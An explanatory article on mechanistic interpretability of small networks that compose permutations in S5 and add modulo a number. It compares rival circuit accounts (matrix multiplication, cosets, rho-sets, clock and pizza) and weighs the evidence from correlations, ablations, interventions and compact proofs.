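Next, they found that each matrix has rank one, so its 16 entries are products of the entries of two vectors. One of these, the shared vector a, was the same in A and B and for all neurons that used the irrep. The remaining vectors formed tight clusters. In the simplest networks, every cluster on the left occurred with every cluster on the right, and the clusters on the right were the negatives of those on the left. In other networks, the vectors split into several groups, with all combinations present within each group. Finally, they confirmed that the matrices ρ(x) move the clusters onto one another,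 so each group is a ρ-set. In a network that fits this description, standard neurons differ in little more than which two of five vectors they use.

He and colleagues have since proved that training produces part of this pattern in networks that square the pre-activation. Each neuron in these networks ends with one irrep and rank-one matrices, and the three matrices obey the same relation. But the theorem doesn't show that the vectors gather into a finite set, and the researchers list as an open problem how the vectors are distributed for irreps of dimension greater than one.

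Networks with squared activations and ReLU networks may differ in how the vector shared by A and B varies across neurons. Squared activations make matrix multiplication possible, but only if this vector points in evenly spread directions across the neurons. In the ReLU networks that fit the ρ-set circuit, it points in only one direction. The second step of the GCR algorithm therefore misdescribes these networks, although the features it uses are correct.

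### Does one irrep plus cosets make a ρ-set?

Wu and colleagues also worked out how the three descriptions of a single weight function relate logically. They call a function f on the group a projected ρ-set if it has the form

f(g) = aᵀρ(g)b,

where at least one element other than the identity leaves b in place. Such a function has both of the properties that the earlier accounts noticed. It belongs to the irrep ρ, since it is a combination of the entries of ρ(g). It is also constant on the left cosets of the stabilizer of b, because all the elements of such a coset move b to the same vector.

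A function that belongs to one irrep need not be constant on cosets, or vice versa. The standard character of S₅ belongs to one irrep, but its largest value occurs only at the identity, so it isn't constant on the cosets of any subgroup with more than one element. The function that is 1 on H₅ and 0 elsewhere is constant on the cosets of H₅, but it has components in both the standard and trivial irreps.

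The two properties together do give a projected ρ-set, under one condition. Suppose that f belongs to ρ, so that f(g) = tr(ρ(g)A) for some matrix A, and that f is constant on the left cosets of H. Replacing g by gh then changes nothing for any h in H, and neither does averaging over all such h. The average is

f(g) = tr(ρ(g)PA),

where P is the average of the matrices ρ(h). This P projects every vector onto the space of vectors that H leaves in place. If that space is a single line, through a vector b, every column of PA is a multiple of b. Then PA = baᵀ for some vector a, and the trace is aᵀρ(g)b. The argument for right cosets is the mirror image.

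The condition holds for the main examples on S₅. H₅ fixes only the multiples of b₅ in the standard irrep, and F₂₀ fixes only a single line in the irrep (2,2,1). However, Wu and colleagues state the result for all subgroups, and their proof relies on the unstated assumption that ρ occurs only once when the group's action on the cosets is decomposed into irreps. This assumption fails for the subgroup of six permutations that fix both 4 and 5. They leave both b₄ and b₅ in place, so the fixed space in the standard irrep is a plane. One function of a permutation g is the number of true statements among "g sends 4 to 1" and "g sends 5 to 2", minus the average count, 2/5. This function belongs to the standard irrep and is constant on the subgroup's left cosets, but writing it takes two terms of the form aᵀρ(g)b.

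The exception doesn't matter for these networks, because the researchers found directly that the matrices have rank one. But the exception means the ρ-set description is slightly stronger than the two older observations combined, even for a single set of weights.

### What did each account miss?

The matrix account is right about the building blocks and, roughly, about the form of the output. It leaves out the pattern in how the neurons combine matrix entries. The account would still hold if the 119 standard neurons of the main network used 119 unrelated mixtures of the 16 entries.

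The coset account correctly describes each neuron's inputs but omits what the neurons have in common. It allows each neuron to assign its own five values to its cosets, but in the ρ-set circuit all 25 neurons use the same five values, the entries of a. The output weights also follow from the same vectors as the input weights.

The shared values let 25 neurons work without mirrored partners. If each neuron had its own values, all the neurons that should lower some wrong candidate's logit might be inactive at once, and that candidate would tie with the right answer.

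Sharing the vector a also makes the right answer's lead the same for every pair of inputs (always 2 in the worked example). Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why training tends to produce a shared vector. They cite a proof that, in networks with squared activations, the solution with the largest possible lead has the same lead on all inputs. They also cite a result that training approaches such a solution as weight decay goes to zero. They present this only as a heuristic explanation because their own networks use ReLUs and some weight decay.

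### The networks that don't fit

Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of their 100 networks trained on S₅. They found by inspection that 45 differed from the ρ-set circuit in at least one of two ways.

In one kind of deviating network, the vector a differs between pairs (b, b′), so the change of variables no longer removes the inputs from the ReLU, and the argument for bi-equivariance fails. The vectors still all lie in a two-dimensional plane. These networks have higher loss and larger weights, which suggest a poorer solution.

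The other kind lacks neurons for some of the pairs. The change of variables turns each pair into another pair, so it works only if every pair has neurons. The researchers don't fully understand how these networks reach high accuracy. They suspect, but haven't confirmed, that the networks approximate the full sum with a sample of its terms, much as the modular-addition networks studied by Yip and colleagues approximate an integral.

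Missing pairs are more common in groups whose ρ-sets are large relative to the group. On S₄, 48% of the networks deviated in one of the two ways, and on A₅, 78% did. A complete circuit on the 12 corners of the icosahedron needs 144 neurons, more than the 128 in the S₅ networks. But a shortage of neurons is probably not the whole reason. For A₅, Wu and colleagues doubled the hidden layer to 256 neurons and weakened the weight decay, and neither change noticeably reduced the problem.

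The published version of the paper is accordingly more cautious than the earlier one. Its abstract calls the new description a step towards unifying the two previous explanations, whereas the earlier abstract said that it "unifies" them. Even in the 45 networks that don't fit the new description, each neuron belongs to a single irrep and is concentrated on cosets. The older observations couldn't settle the matter because a network can match both earlier descriptions at every neuron and still compute its answers in a way that none of the three accounts explains.

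## What evidence can tell the competing accounts apart?

Researchers have supported each account with measurements, but many of those measurements would have come out much the same if the account were false. How much a result supports an account therefore depends on how likely that result would be if a rival account were true.

### Correlation, variance and ablation

Chughtai and colleagues began with the correlation between a network's logits and the characters. Any network that solves the task shows such a correlation, even one that has only memorized the multiplication table. Suppose a network gives the right answer a logit of 1 and every other candidate 0. On S₅, this pattern is a weighted sum of all seven characters, so together they explain all of its variance. Its cosine similarity with each character is the irrep's dimension divided by √120, which is 0.37 for the standard irrep, 0.09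 for the sign and 0.55 for 6d. These values are all far above the threshold of 0.005 for a key representation.

The right answer's average lead over the other candidates is a positively weighted sum of the logits' overlaps with the non-trivial characters. The logits of a network that answers correctly must therefore correlate with at least one of these characters. The original result is informative because only two characters correlated with the main network's logits. This rules out the memorized table, but it is also consistent with the coset and ρ-set accounts.

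The variance of the neurons doesn't separate the accounts any better. In the main network, the entries of ρ(xy) explain 11.3% of the variance of the standard neurons, which Chughtai and colleagues took as a sign that the neurons calculate the matrix product. One can calculate the same shares for the example coset neuron with pre-activation 2(k − j), which only subtracts one number from another.

| | ρ(x) | ρ(y) | ρ(xy) | Other |
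|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard neurons, main network | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |
| Example coset neuron | 38.8% | 38.8% | 11.8% | 10.6% |

Replacing the neuron's evenly spaced values with others gives ρ(xy) a share between 4.8% and 11.8%, so the measured figures are close to what a coset neuron would produce. No comparable figures can be derived from the GCR account, because it doesn't specify how the ReLUs carry out the multiplication.

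Ablation results can also fail to tell the accounts apart, although ablations seem more demanding because they change the network and measure the result. Chughtai and colleagues kept only the ρ(xy) part of the hidden layer and found that the loss fell, which they took as confirmation that the rest was noise. The loss would also fall in the worked ρ-set circuit on S₅, whose neurons never multiply matrices. Keeping only the ρ(xy) part of a neuron replaces its output with the average over all inputs that have the same product. For the neuron that detects whether xy sends 5 to 1, this average is 0 if it does and 2 if it doesn't. Applied to all 25 neurons, the ablation itself produces the characters, making the logits exactly twice the standard character. The right answer still scores 8, while the best wrong candidate drops from 6 to 4, so the loss falls.

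Stander and colleagues ablated neurons according to how closely they follow cosets. In the median S₅ network, 24 of the 128 neurons had a coset concentration of 10⁻⁵ or more (lower values mean a closer fit), and removing them left accuracy at 100%. Lowering the threshold to 10⁻⁷ removed 42 neurons from the median network and still left its accuracy at 100%, but accuracy collapsed in many other networks. The networks therefore rely mostly on the neurons that follow cosets most closely. They would also do so if they used ρ-set circuits, because all the neurons in those circuits are coset neurons. An ablation can refute an account by showing that the parts it relies on are unnecessary, but it can't show what the necessary parts compute.

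### Breaking the circuit on purpose

Stander and colleagues were aware of this weakness and wrote that observational evidence was not enough. They therefore altered 128 trained S₅ networks in four ways and predicted the effect of each from the coset account:

- **Swapping the embeddings.** The left and right embeddings store cosets of different kinds, so exchanging them should ruin the network.
- **Flipping signs.** A neuron detects a coset when its two inputs cancel. They still cancel if both change sign, but not if only one does.
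- **Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value.** A ReLU neuron can be inactive even when xy lies outside its coset. The absolute value is zero only when the two inputs cancel, so it should be a better detector.
- **Adding noise.** If zero is the threshold for membership, noise that shifts the neurons upwards should do more damage than noise that shifts them downwards.

All four predictions came true. Wu and colleagues then made the same changes to 128 networks trained to add modulo 53. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and {0}, so these networks can't be using the coset method. In the table, N(1, 1) stands for random noise with mean 1 and variance 1.

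| Change | S₅ accuracy | S₅ loss | Mod 53 accuracy | Mod 53 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.55% | 0.0711 |
| Swap embeddings | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Flip both signs | 100% | 1.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.69% | 0.0663 |
| Flip left sign | 0% | 22.39 | 0.00% | 17.2 |
| Flip right sign | 0% | 22.36 | 0.00% | 17.2 |
| Absolute value | 100% | 3.69 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Noise N(0, 0.1) | 99.99% | 2.96 × 10⁻⁶ | 99.51% | 0.0752 |
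| Noise N(0, 1) | 97.8% | 0.0017 | 76.90% | 0.829 |
| Noise N(1, 1) | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
| Noise N(−1, 1) | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.780 |

The networks modulo 53 started with a much higher loss because Wu and colleagues trained them for fewer steps. Even so, every effect that Stander and colleagues had predicted for S₅ also appeared in these networks.

The swap fails because each embedding feeds into its own part of the linear layer, so after the swap each passes through weights that training had fitted to the other. This has nothing to do with cosets, and the swap fails even modulo 53, where the order of the inputs doesn't affect the answer. In both groups, the loss after the swap is close to the loss from giving every candidate the same probability, which is 4.79 for S₅ and 3.97 modulo 53.

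The GCR algorithm also explains the results of the sign flips. Negating either matrix negates the product, since (−ρ(x))ρ(y) = −ρ(xy), so the right answer gets the lowest score instead of the highest. Accuracy therefore falls to zero, which is below chance, and the loss is much worse than if every answer had equal probability. Negating both matrices leaves the product unchanged. Networks that multiply matrices could therefore have produced the same results in all three of Stander and colleagues' sign tests.

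A likely explanation for the noise result is that an upward shift keeps more neurons active, so more of the noise gets past the ReLU. This explanation would apply to almost any ReLU network.

### Why does the absolute value lower the loss?

This result follows from the design of the network, although Stander and colleagues considered it their most distinctive and called it a strange property that GCR doesn't predict. A neuron's output is the sum of u/2 and |u|/2, where u is the pre-activation. The u/2 half only passes on separate terms for x and y, which can't give the right answer a lead on average. The whole average lead therefore comes from the |u|/2 half, and replacing the ReLU with the absolute value doubles it, whatever algorithm the network uses. A larger lead normally means a lower loss in a network that is already almost always right.

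Wu and colleagues explain the effect for the ρ-set circuit. In that circuit, the u/2 term cancels completely when the unembedding sums the neurons, so the new activation doubles the circuit's logits.

The size of the improvement is also roughly what doubling the logits would produce. Doubling them squares the ratio of each wrong candidate's probability to the right answer's, so a small loss should shrink to about its square or less. Modulo 53, the loss falls from 0.0711 to 0.0045, and the square of 0.0711 is 0.0051. On S₅, the loss starts at 1.97 × 10⁻⁶, whose square is about 3.9 × 10⁻¹², and falls to about a tenth of that square. These losses are averages over many networks, so an exact match would be surprising.

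Wu and colleagues conclude only that the interventions could have given strong evidence against the coset account but give little evidence for it, because a network that can't be using cosets also produces the predicted effects. The replication therefore doesn't show that the S₅ networks ignore cosets. Stander and colleagues also predicted only the direction of each effect, and the sizes differ considerably between the S₅ networks and the others. For example, noise with mean 1 lowers accuracy by 12 percentage points in the S₅ networks and by about 50 in the others. An account that also predicted the sizes could be tested more strictly.

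Wu and colleagues took the 55 S₅ networks that fit the ρ-set account and replaced their trained weights with the exact weights of a ρ-set circuit, first one type of weight at a time and then all together. Replacing all the weights lowered every network's loss. This is better evidence than a sign flip because the account has to be specific enough to supply every weight. It still doesn't measure how much the original network's answers could differ from those of its replacement.

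### How a compact proof works

A compact proof supplies that missing measurement. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method with small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running such a network on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million, establishes its accuracy. An explanation of the weights should make it possible to guarantee high accuracy with less computation.

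One paper describes a proof as an ablation under worst-case assumptions. A researcher running an ordinary ablation might replace the unexplained parts of a network with their average values, but a proof must hold even if those parts take the values that would hurt performance most. Across 151 networks, checking every input took about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gave the true average accuracy, 99.92%. A proof that used some knowledge of the network's structure guaranteed 95.3% with about 2²⁵ operations, and a shorter proof guaranteed 70.2% with about 2²¹. Researchers can therefore judge an explanation by how much accuracy a proof based on it guarantees for a given amount of computation.

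For group composition, Wu and colleagues wrote a program called a verifier, which receives a network's weights and a proposed explanation of each neuron. It proceeds in four steps:

1. Build an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of inputs, calculate a lower bound on the idealized network's margin, the amount by which the right answer's logit exceeds the best wrong one.
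3. Calculate an upper bound on how far the real network's logits could differ from the idealized ones in a way that reduces this margin.
4. Count the pairs for which the margin is larger than the possible difference. The real network must answer all of these correctly.

In the worked ρ-set circuit, for example, the margin between the correct answer's logit and the highest wrong one is always 2. If every logit of a real network differed from the circuit's by less than 1, the correct answer would still have the highest logit.

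The guaranteed accuracy never exceeds the true accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong. A bad explanation lowers the guarantee because it produces an idealized network that is far from the real one or has a small margin. A proof is therefore stronger evidence than a correlation or an ablation, which can seem to support a false account. A false account could get a high guarantee only if its idealized network gave the right answers and nearly the same logits as the real one.

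For m neurons and a group of size |G|, the computation needed to check every input grows as m|G|³, while the computation for the compact proof grows as m|G|². The ρ-set account shortens the second step because an exact circuit can be checked with one pair of inputs. In the third step, the verifier compares the overall sizes of the weight errors and the activations, which is faster than calculating every logit but overestimates the difference.

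### What the verifiers could guarantee

The coset verifier could not guarantee an accuracy above 0% for any of the 100 networks trained on S₅. The ρ-set verifier guaranteed 50.4% on average, and at least 95% for 45 of the networks. For the 55 networks that fit the ρ-set account on inspection, the average guarantee was 91.7%. These 55 account for essentially the whole overall average, so the guarantees for the 45 networks that did not fit were almost exactly zero.

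The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. This speedup is modest, given that the theoretical amounts of computation differ by a factor of |G|, which is 120 for S₅. It should grow with the size of the group. These times don't include finding the explanation. Wu and colleagues generated several explanations automatically for each network and kept the one with the highest guarantee. This selection doesn't bias the result, because every guarantee is valid on its own.

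The failed proofs were also useful, because only they revealed that the researchers didn't understand some of the networks. Checks on individual neurons had found no problems.

However, a guarantee about accuracy doesn't cover how confident a network is in its answers. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of turning their results into guarantees about the loss, but neither gave a meaningful bound.

### Does a guarantee of zero refute the coset account?

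A verifier can fail because it relies on a poor explanation or because it turns a good one into a poor proof. The coset account is informal, so Wu and colleagues had to decide what it implies about the weights. Their coset verifier averages each neuron's input weights over its cosets, makes the output weights equal outside the coset the neuron detects, and sets the output bias to zero. For each coset, it then makes the pessimistic assumption that the neurons that detect it produce only as much output as they do for the least favourable input outside it.

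This assumption is too pessimistic for some networks that work perfectly. In the worked example with 25 neurons, each coset has only one neuron, which is inactive for half of the inputs outside the coset. The verifier would therefore treat the output for every coset as zero and guarantee only 0% accuracy, even though the circuit is always right and all its neurons follow cosets exactly. If each neuron had a mirrored partner, the same verifier would guarantee 100%.

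However, the coset verifier's failure is partly due to the coset account itself. A verifier that used the fact that all 25 neurons share the same five values could guarantee 100% accuracy for the circuit, but that fact is part of the ρ-set account, not the coset account. In the trained networks, the coset verifier found positive margins, but they were much smaller than its upper bound on the difference between the idealized and real logits. The idealized weights it built from the coset account were therefore too crude to support a guarantee. The coset account also leaves out the large output bias, but this was not the only obstacle, because the verifier also guaranteed nothing for networks trained without one.

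They concede that some of their assumptions may have been unnecessarily strong, and that "the translation from an informal explanation into a rigorous bound is itself informal". They consider a high guarantee strong evidence for an explanation, but a guarantee of zero only weak evidence against it. They accept that the coset account contains real insights that its guarantee of zero doesn't reflect. They give no results for a GCR verifier. Building an idealized network for the GCR account would require knowing how the ReLUs multiply matrices.

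In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) use this dispute to argue that the field needs agreed criteria for choosing between explanations. They favour compact proofs because the method rewards both accuracy and simplicity. Another of their criteria is that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that one can't easily adjust it to fit contrary data. The ρ-set account, which Jaburi helped develop, does well on this criterion because fixing the vectors also fixes the relative weights of all the neurons in the circuit. The other two accounts leave many of the weights open.

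No one yet knows how to get useful guarantees for much larger networks. Gross and colleagues identified the main obstacle. A guarantee has to cover the worst case for every part of the network that looks like noise, and these worst cases add up across components until the guarantee is useless, even if the actual noise is small.

### Can several explanations pass the same tests?

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data can determine its parameters uniquely. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable in this sense. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept the networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR is addition modulo 2, the smallest non-trivial case of group composition.

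One XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons contained 85 subnetworks that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each subnetwork could be read as a combination of logic gates in 536 different ways. A second test checked where the network might implement either of two candidate algorithms. An algorithm matched a set of neurons if changing its intermediate values had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. Both algorithms had matches, 159 in total.

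As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of interpretations found by starting from subnetworks rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the numbers, which suggests that richer tasks allow fewer rival explanations. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, while composition in S₅ has 14,400, so the XOR counts shouldn't be assumed to hold for networks that compose permutations. The dispute over those networks shows that rival explanations persist on a richer task, though there are three serious candidates instead of thousands.

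The accounts are hard to tell apart partly because researchers must decide how to match an algorithm to a network. They usually look for an alignment map, a function that translates the network's hidden state into the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complicated. They achieved a perfect match even with randomly initialized language models that couldn't do the task.

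Allowing only linear maps blocks that proof, but not every false match. In November 2026, Sutter, Yao and colleagues described in *Parasite Features* how one can arise. Suppose one direction in a language model's hidden state separates masculine from feminine subjects, and an unrelated direction controls whether the next verb is "is" or "are". A linear map can combine the two directions into a single variable. Changing this variable then makes it look as though the model chooses the verb's number by the subject's gender. They found such false features in experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and concluded that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient.

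These results also limit what one can conclude from the matrices ρ(xy) that Chughtai and colleagues recovered from the hidden layer by a linear change of basis. They did not check whether the network responds to changes in those matrices as the GCR algorithm would.

Having several valid explanations need not be a problem. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful for predicting or controlling a network even if it isn't the only one. This defence works best when the explanations are interchangeable in practice. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared the circuits produced by different but defensible choices of analysis and found that they were not functionally interchangeable.

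### When are two descriptions the same algorithm?

For the standard irrep of S₅, the central quantities of the GCR and coset accounts contain exactly the same information. Let b₁ and b₅ be two of the five vectors in the ρ-set. Then

b₁ᵀρ(xy)b₅ + 1/5

equals 1 if xy sends 5 to 1, and 0 otherwise. Each of the 25 coset memberships is therefore a linear function of the 16 entries of ρ(xy). The reverse is also true, as each matrix entry is a linear combination of the memberships. A test that allows linear alignment maps can't distinguish a hidden layer that contains ρ(xy) from one that contains the memberships. If these quantities were all that mattered, the two teams would have been describing the same algorithm in different words.

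Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a stricter criterion, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. They tested a measure based on this idea on six hand-coded methods for checking whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10. Four of the methods sort the list and two count its entries. They generated 100 networks for each method and measured how similar the hidden representations were, on a scale where 1 means indistinguishable. The sorting methods had an average similarity of 0.43 with one another, but only 0.01 with the counting methods.

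By this criterion, the coset and ρ-set accounts describe different algorithms. Every exact ρ-set circuit of the kind found in these networks is also a coset circuit. But one can build a coset circuit that is not a ρ-set circuit by giving each pair of mirrored neurons its own five values. The GCR algorithm differs from both because it requires scores that are exact characters.

The verdict also depends on how much detail an interpretation includes. All three accounts fit a description as general as "find functions of xy that belong to a few irreps, and use them to pick out the answer". Sun and Toneva show that defining equivalence without fixing a level of abstraction leads to pathological results. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) defends a permissive view, on which a network implements an algorithm if some suitable translation between the two lets us control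 the network through the algorithm's variables. On this view, a network could implement several algorithms at once, and there would be no single answer to which one it really uses.

The descriptions still differ in ways one can check. With the standard irrep, the GCR algorithm gives the same score to all ten wrong candidates that differ from the right answer by a single swap. The ρ-set circuit in the worked example gives them different scores, so it comes much closer to making some of these mistakes than others.

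## What happens in groups that have no subgroups to use?

Under addition modulo a prime, as in the experiments modulo 53, the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group. Each coset of {0} is a single number, and the only coset of the whole group contains every number, so knowing which coset the answer is in either identifies it completely or does not narrow it down at all. Networks still learn to add modulo a prime, often with only a few frequencies.

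An explanation based on cosets must either exclude these groups or loosen the idea of a coset. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) loosens it to reconcile the coset circuits with two other circuits reported for modular addition, called the clock and the pizza.

### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained transformers to add modulo 59. The clock and pizza circuits both begin by placing each number x on a circle at the point (cos ωx, sin ωx), where ω = 2πk/59 and k is the frequency.

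The clock circuit, which is the cyclic case of the GCR algorithm, adds the two angles. It gives a candidate z the logit

cos(ω(x + y − z)).

The pizza circuit adds the two points instead of their angles. Their midpoint lies inside the circle, on the line through the centre at angle ω(x + y)/2, and its distance from the centre is |cos(ω(x − y)/2)|. The lines for different sums divide the disc into slices, hence the name. The hidden layer doubles the angle of the midpoint, which gives the logit

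|cos(ω(x − y)/2)| · cos(ω(x + y − z)).

The clock algorithm must multiply functions of the two inputs, which attention can help with, while the pizza algorithm needs only absolute values, which ReLUs can easily compute. For instance, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every angle t.

Zhong and colleagues compared a network with fixed, equal attention (Model A) to one that learned its attention (Model B). If a network adds the two embeddings, a small change to either one has the same effect on a logit, so the gradients for the two inputs should match. The pizza formula also predicts that the right answer's logit depends on x − y. They measured this dependence with a score from 0 to 1, where a lower score means stronger dependence.

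| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two gradients | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Independence from x − y | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The researchers then varied the strength of attention between these two extremes. As attention grew stronger, one-layer transformers changed fairly sharply from pizza-like to clock-like, and wider networks needed stronger attention to make the change. They concluded that small changes in the set-up can lead to different algorithms.

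### Why one pizza is not enough

On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, as are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, but the first pair sums to 8 and the second to 10, so a network could not tell the two sums apart from the midpoint alone.

When the modulus is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but some are nearly opposite. Model A's three main circles have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite at frequency 17, where the pizza factor is 0.03. At that frequency, the right answer leads the next candidate by only 0.00015, compared with 0.0057 for a clock, so a tiny error elsewhere in the network can reverse the ranking. For the same two numbers, the factor is 0.53 at frequency 3 and 0.34 at frequency 44, so adding several frequencies helps with pairs that any one of them handles badly. With a single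 circle, Model A got only 32.8% of sums right.

Zhong and colleagues prove that any function that adds the same mixture of sine and cosine for both inputs must contain the factor cos(ω(x − y)/2), so the factor doesn't come from a peculiar choice of weights.

A network can avoid the problem by using separate phases for its two inputs, so that each neuron adds cos(ωx + φ) and cos(ωy + ψ). The input pairs that cancel then vary from neuron to neuron, so no pair is weak for all of them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if the phases are random and independent, and each output wave has phase φ + ψ, ReLU neurons of this kind add correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as their number grows. Averaged over the phases, the logits have exactly the clock's form even though no neuron multiplies, so clock-like logits are weak evidence for a clock circuit.

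### Adding ReLUs as numerical integration

Zhong and colleagues observed the pizza's doubling step and checked it by running through all the inputs, but did not explain it. Yip and colleagues explained it by showing that the sum over neurons approximates an integral over phases. In their main network, the sum differed from the integral by 3% to 5%, depending on the frequency. They could guarantee an error of at most 48% to 70% from the weights alone, without running through the inputs. These bounds are loose, but they are below the 100% error of an explanation that predicts nothing.

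In 100 of 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and output weights. Those 100 networks contained 358 groups of neurons that shared a frequency, and the integration error was below 10% in 82% of these groups.

One result looked wrong at first. Although these networks had fixed, equal attention, the clock formula explained 98% of the variance of the main network's logits and the pizza formula only 86%. The difference comes from the doubled frequencies, which most neurons carry as a weak second wave. Up to a constant factor, this wave adds

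−cos(ω(x − y)) · cos(ω(x + y − z))

to the logits. If x and y are nearly opposite, −cos(ω(x − y)) is close to 1, so the second wave raises the right answer just where the pizza factor fails. If x and y are equal, it lowers the right answer, which has a large lead to spare. Over all pairs the changes cancel out, so the second wave only evens out the lead.

Zhong and colleagues had also noticed these doubled frequencies, but thought they no longer played a significant role in trained networks, partly because the frequencies alone gave an accuracy of only 16.7%. That test would not reveal their function, because a component that moves the lead from some pairs to others can't solve the task alone.

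### Approximate cosets

A neuron's weights can form a wave whether or not the group has useful subgroups. Modulo 66, a wave of frequency 11 repeats every six numbers, so it is constant on the cosets of the subgroup {0, 6, 12, …, 60}. Modulo 67, a wave of the same frequency doesn't repeat within the 67 numbers, but it has nearly equal values at numbers where its phase is nearly the same.

McCracken and colleagues use this closeness to define approximate cosets. For a frequency k that shares no factor with n, let d be the number for which kd = 1 modulo n. Adding d to a number moves it one place around the circle of frequency k. An approximate coset is an unbroken run of such steps around some number c:

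{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}.

If k and n share a factor, several numbers occupy the same place on the circle, and these form an exact coset.

The algorithm takes its name from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, only one number modulo 91 leaves the remainder 3 on division by 7 and 10 on division by 13, and that number is 10. Each remainder specifies a coset, and the answer is where the cosets meet. The approximate version has four steps:

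1. Choose a few frequencies at random, about as many as the logarithm of n.
2. For each frequency, build a group of neurons whose weights for x and y are waves of that frequency, with varied phases.
3. Give each neuron an output wave of the same frequency, with its peak at the sum of the two input peaks. Each group then gives its highest scores to an approximate coset around x + y.
4. Add the scores of all the groups and choose the highest.

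An example is 5 + 8 modulo 11, which is 2, with frequencies 1 and 3. The step for frequency 1 is 1, and the step for frequency 3 is 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which is 1 modulo 11.

For example, a neuron of frequency 3 might have left weights that peak at 1, right weights that peak at 4 and output weights that peak at 5. The left input 5 is one step from 1, and the right input 8 is one step from 4. Both weights are therefore cos(2π/11) = 0.84, and the neuron is strongly active. It raises 5 the most, then 9 and 1, then 2 and 8, and it lowers the other six possible answers. The correct answer, 2, is two steps from the output peak because each input adds one step.

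Neurons with other phases have other peaks. If the phases are evenly spread, each group's total is a multiple of the clock formula:

| Candidate z | Frequency 1 | Frequency 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.84 | −0.14 | 0.70 |
| 5 and 10 | −0.14 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 6 and 9 | −0.65 | 0.84 | 0.19 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.42 | −0.96 | −0.54 |
| 7 and 8 | −0.96 | −0.65 | −1.61 |

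Frequency 1 gives positive scores to 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and frequency 3 gives them to 2, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Only 2, the right answer, is in both sets. Adding frequency 3 increases its lead from 0.16 to 1.30.

### Why about log n frequencies are enough

At a randomly chosen frequency, a wrong candidate lands at a roughly random point on the circle. It scores close to the right answer only if it lands near the top at almost every frequency, and the chance of that shrinks exponentially with the number of frequencies. There are n − 1 wrong candidates, so the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to outscore them all grows like log n.

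McCracken and colleagues make this precise for m random frequencies of equal strength. They derive that, with probability at least p, the right answer leads every other candidate by more than δm if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2p)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For p = 1/2 and δ = 0.156, this simplifies to m > ln n, where ln n is 4.1 for n = 59 and 8.5 for n = 4,999. The paper states the result as a theorem, but the derivation relies on approximations that are poor for some candidates, and the appendix calls it a heuristic. The growth rate is still right, since Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of random numbers, also gives log n when n is prime.

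The argument shows that log n frequencies are enough for a comfortable lead, but not that networks will learn that number in training. In the experiments, networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned nearly all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies. Networks with an added embedding or second layer learned only a handful, and the researchers don't know why.

### How well do the networks fit?

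The experiments covered ordinary networks and transformers with one to four layers. The transformers had either fixed or learned attention. For moduli between 3 and 4,999, a logarithmic curve closely fitted the number of frequencies. To test the shape of the neurons' weights, McCracken and colleagues trained 500 one-layer networks modulo 59 for each of three architectures and four widths. One wave per input fitted most neurons well, and the fit improved with width.

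They also replaced neurons in trained networks with their fitted waves, using ten seeds for each combination of learning rate and weight decay. Over much of this range, every network kept 100% accuracy. In transformers with several layers, the later layers also needed waves in x + y. In another experiment, about a quarter of the runs had some neurons that combined several frequencies.

This is strong evidence for waves but weaker evidence for cosets. The central theorem states that first-layer neurons activate on an approximate coset containing the right answer. But the definition allows an approximate coset to be a run of any length, up to the whole group, and according to the proof, any sinusoidal function would satisfy the theorem. The example neuron modulo 11 is active for 61 of the 121 input pairs, but it raises the right answer's score in only 27 of them and lowers it in the other 34,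 though usually with a weaker activation. The network succeeds by adding up many graded scores rather than by having each active neuron rule candidates in or out.

Composite moduli could have provided a sharper test, because networks can then use either exact or approximate cosets. Modulo 66, all the architectures favoured frequencies that give exact cosets, which McCracken and colleagues call strong evidence for their algorithm. There was no such preference among 100,000 networks trained modulo 91. The researchers count this as strong evidence too, because it suggests that networks do the same thing for prime and composite moduli. Since they take both results as support, their account doesn't predict either one.

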